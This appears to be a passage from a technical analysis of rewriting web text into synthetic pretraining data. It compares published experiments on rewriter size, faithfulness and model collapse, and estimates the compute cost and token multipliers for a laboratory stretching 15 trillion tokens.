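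Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), mostly from Hugging Face, have since run an independent comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half real and half rewritten. They tested two simple instructions that DatologyAI had used as baselines, asking a model to continue or summarise a page. Neither produced better results than training on plain DCLM text, which scored 13.8 on their 12 tests. They did not test DatologyAI's full method, so its larger gains still lack independent confirmation.

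Other formats worked better. Turning pages into mathematical problems raised the score to 15.3, and turning them into tables raised it to 14.8. These formats helped most with factual knowledge and reading comprehension, but models trained on real web text did better on two tests of everyday common sense.

Niklaus and colleagues also found that rewriting makes poor pages much more useful. A model trained only on poor pages scored 8.8, and one trained only on good educational pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones raised the score to 13.0. Rewriting good pages gave 14.3.

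This matters for the laboratory's 135 trillion extra tokens. Rejected pages contain facts that are missing from the good ones, and rewriting may make those facts easier to learn. The earlier calculations counted each extra token as a tenth of a good one, which may be too low for rewritten pages. But neither team measured how much rewritten poor pages lower the loss on ordinary writing.

### What the rewriting model adds

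Rewriting a page may make its contents easier for a model to learn, or add things the rewriting model learned elsewhere. It can't add a fact that was missing from both the page and the rewriting model, unless the model guesses correctly. A leading lab would benefit mainly from making text easier to learn, because its best rewriting model has probably already trained on the text the lab is short of.

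Experiments with different rewriters suggest that added knowledge isn't the main reason for the gains:

- In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, mathematical problems written by a model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.3, and those written by one with 27 billion gave 14.8.
- Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but 70 billion brought no further improvement.
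- Of the four models that Maini and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text.

If rewriting helped by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, larger models should have been better rewriters, because they know more. But even the small rewriters had trained on far more text than the models trained in these experiments, so they could still have added a good deal of knowledge.

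Yu and Xiong provide more direct evidence that keeping a rewriter close to its source makes its text more useful. Before they trained their rewriter, 57% of its question-and-answer versions gave an answer that was wrong or unsupported by the source. After training, 96% were faithful. Without the reward for faithfulness, the text was worth 13.8 billion effective tokens instead of 34.1 billion.

The cleanest test of rewriting would use a rewriter trained only on the scarce text. Kim and colleagues could not use one, because a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions reliably. They expect their gains to hold at scales large enough for such a model to do so.

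### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text could also make models worse. Kang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shumailov and others in which each new model trains on the output of the one before. Rare content gradually disappears and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. According to the long-tail argument, rare content is what a model gains from a larger training run, so losing it would remove the benefit of that run.

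Even a single rewrite can lose detail. The Wikipedia-style rewrites in Kim and colleagues' experiment averaged 708 tokens, while the original pages averaged 1,243.

Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which as little as 1% synthetic text damaged a small model trained on simple stories. In their own much larger runs, rephrased text did no such damage, but textbook chapters generated from keywords produced roughly the pattern the theory predicts.

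Keeping real text in the mixture helps. Models that Niklaus and colleagues trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text was real. The other three formats they tested also did better in a mixture. Yu and Xiong kept all their real pages and found that the rewritten ones covered similar subjects, though the wording was still somewhat less varied.

Kang and colleagues tested only one round, in which a model trains on text from an existing model. Laboratories train successive generations of models, and newer web crawls contain more machine-written pages, so repeated rounds could still cause problems that would not appear after one.

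OpenAI's Orion is the best-known reported failure. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous employees said that pretraining on synthetic data had made Orion too much like earlier models. In The Decoder's account, one employee only feared this would happen. Neither account specifies whether the older models that produced the data rewrote existing documents or wrote from scratch. Text written from scratch would be more likely to have this effect, because all of its content comes from the older models.

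### Synthetic text in large runs

Developers have used synthetic text on a large scale despite these concerns. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large with methods that build on BeyondWeb. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mixture of 20 trillion.

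If the mixture included all 8 trillion synthetic tokens, they made up about 40% of it, so roughly 7 trillion of the tokens the model trained on were synthetic and about 10 trillion were written by people. That is slightly more human-written text than the earlier estimate of at most 9 trillion tokens. Trinity Large shows that a company can use rewritten text at this scale, but it isn't independent support for BeyondWeb, because the company behind BeyondWeb also prepared Trinity Large's data.

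The compute needed for rewriting is unlikely to stop a large laboratory. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with a small model in about 14,700 hours of H100 chip time. At that rate, 135 trillion tokens would take about 4 million chip-hours. Training the laboratory's 750-billion-parameter model on 150 trillion tokens would take about 470 million, assuming that the chips run at 40% of full speed. Rewriting would therefore add less than 1% to the compute used for training. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter, running at the speed of an earlier project that Niklaus and colleagues cite, would add about a quarter.

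### Stretching 15 trillion tokens

The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that rewriting could reduce the number of passes the laboratory needs from ten. If rewriting makes its 15 trillion tokens as useful as 22 trillion unique tokens, a multiplier of 1.48, the laboratory needs fewer than seven passes to reach 150 trillion. With a multiplier of 1.80, it has the equivalent of 27 trillion unique tokens. The table shows how much of the gain expected from fresh text each plan would give, using the two formulas for repeated text that disagreed most.

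| Plan | Muennighoff and colleagues | Chai and Xiong, extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeats | 92% | 40% |
| Simple rephrasing (1.48×) | 95% | 75% |
| Best method (1.80×) | 96% | 84% |

Rewriting recovers much of the loss if repeating text works badly, but adds little if repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text, because there is then little loss to recover. In both cases the laboratory would get at least three quarters of the expected gain without adding any lower-quality pages.

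But the multipliers come from a supply of text 75,000 times smaller than the laboratory's and a model 2,500 times smaller. If large models do learn less from new wording, the multipliers would be lower at the laboratory's scale. Simple rephrasing also levelled off at about 32 versions, so the laboratory could not count on it for its next tenfold increase too.

The Kimi Team used rewritten text in a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens, but still described synthetic data for continued scaling as "an active area of investigation". Patel and Han compared datasets from 2019 to 2025 and also left open how far machine-written text can extend the supply.
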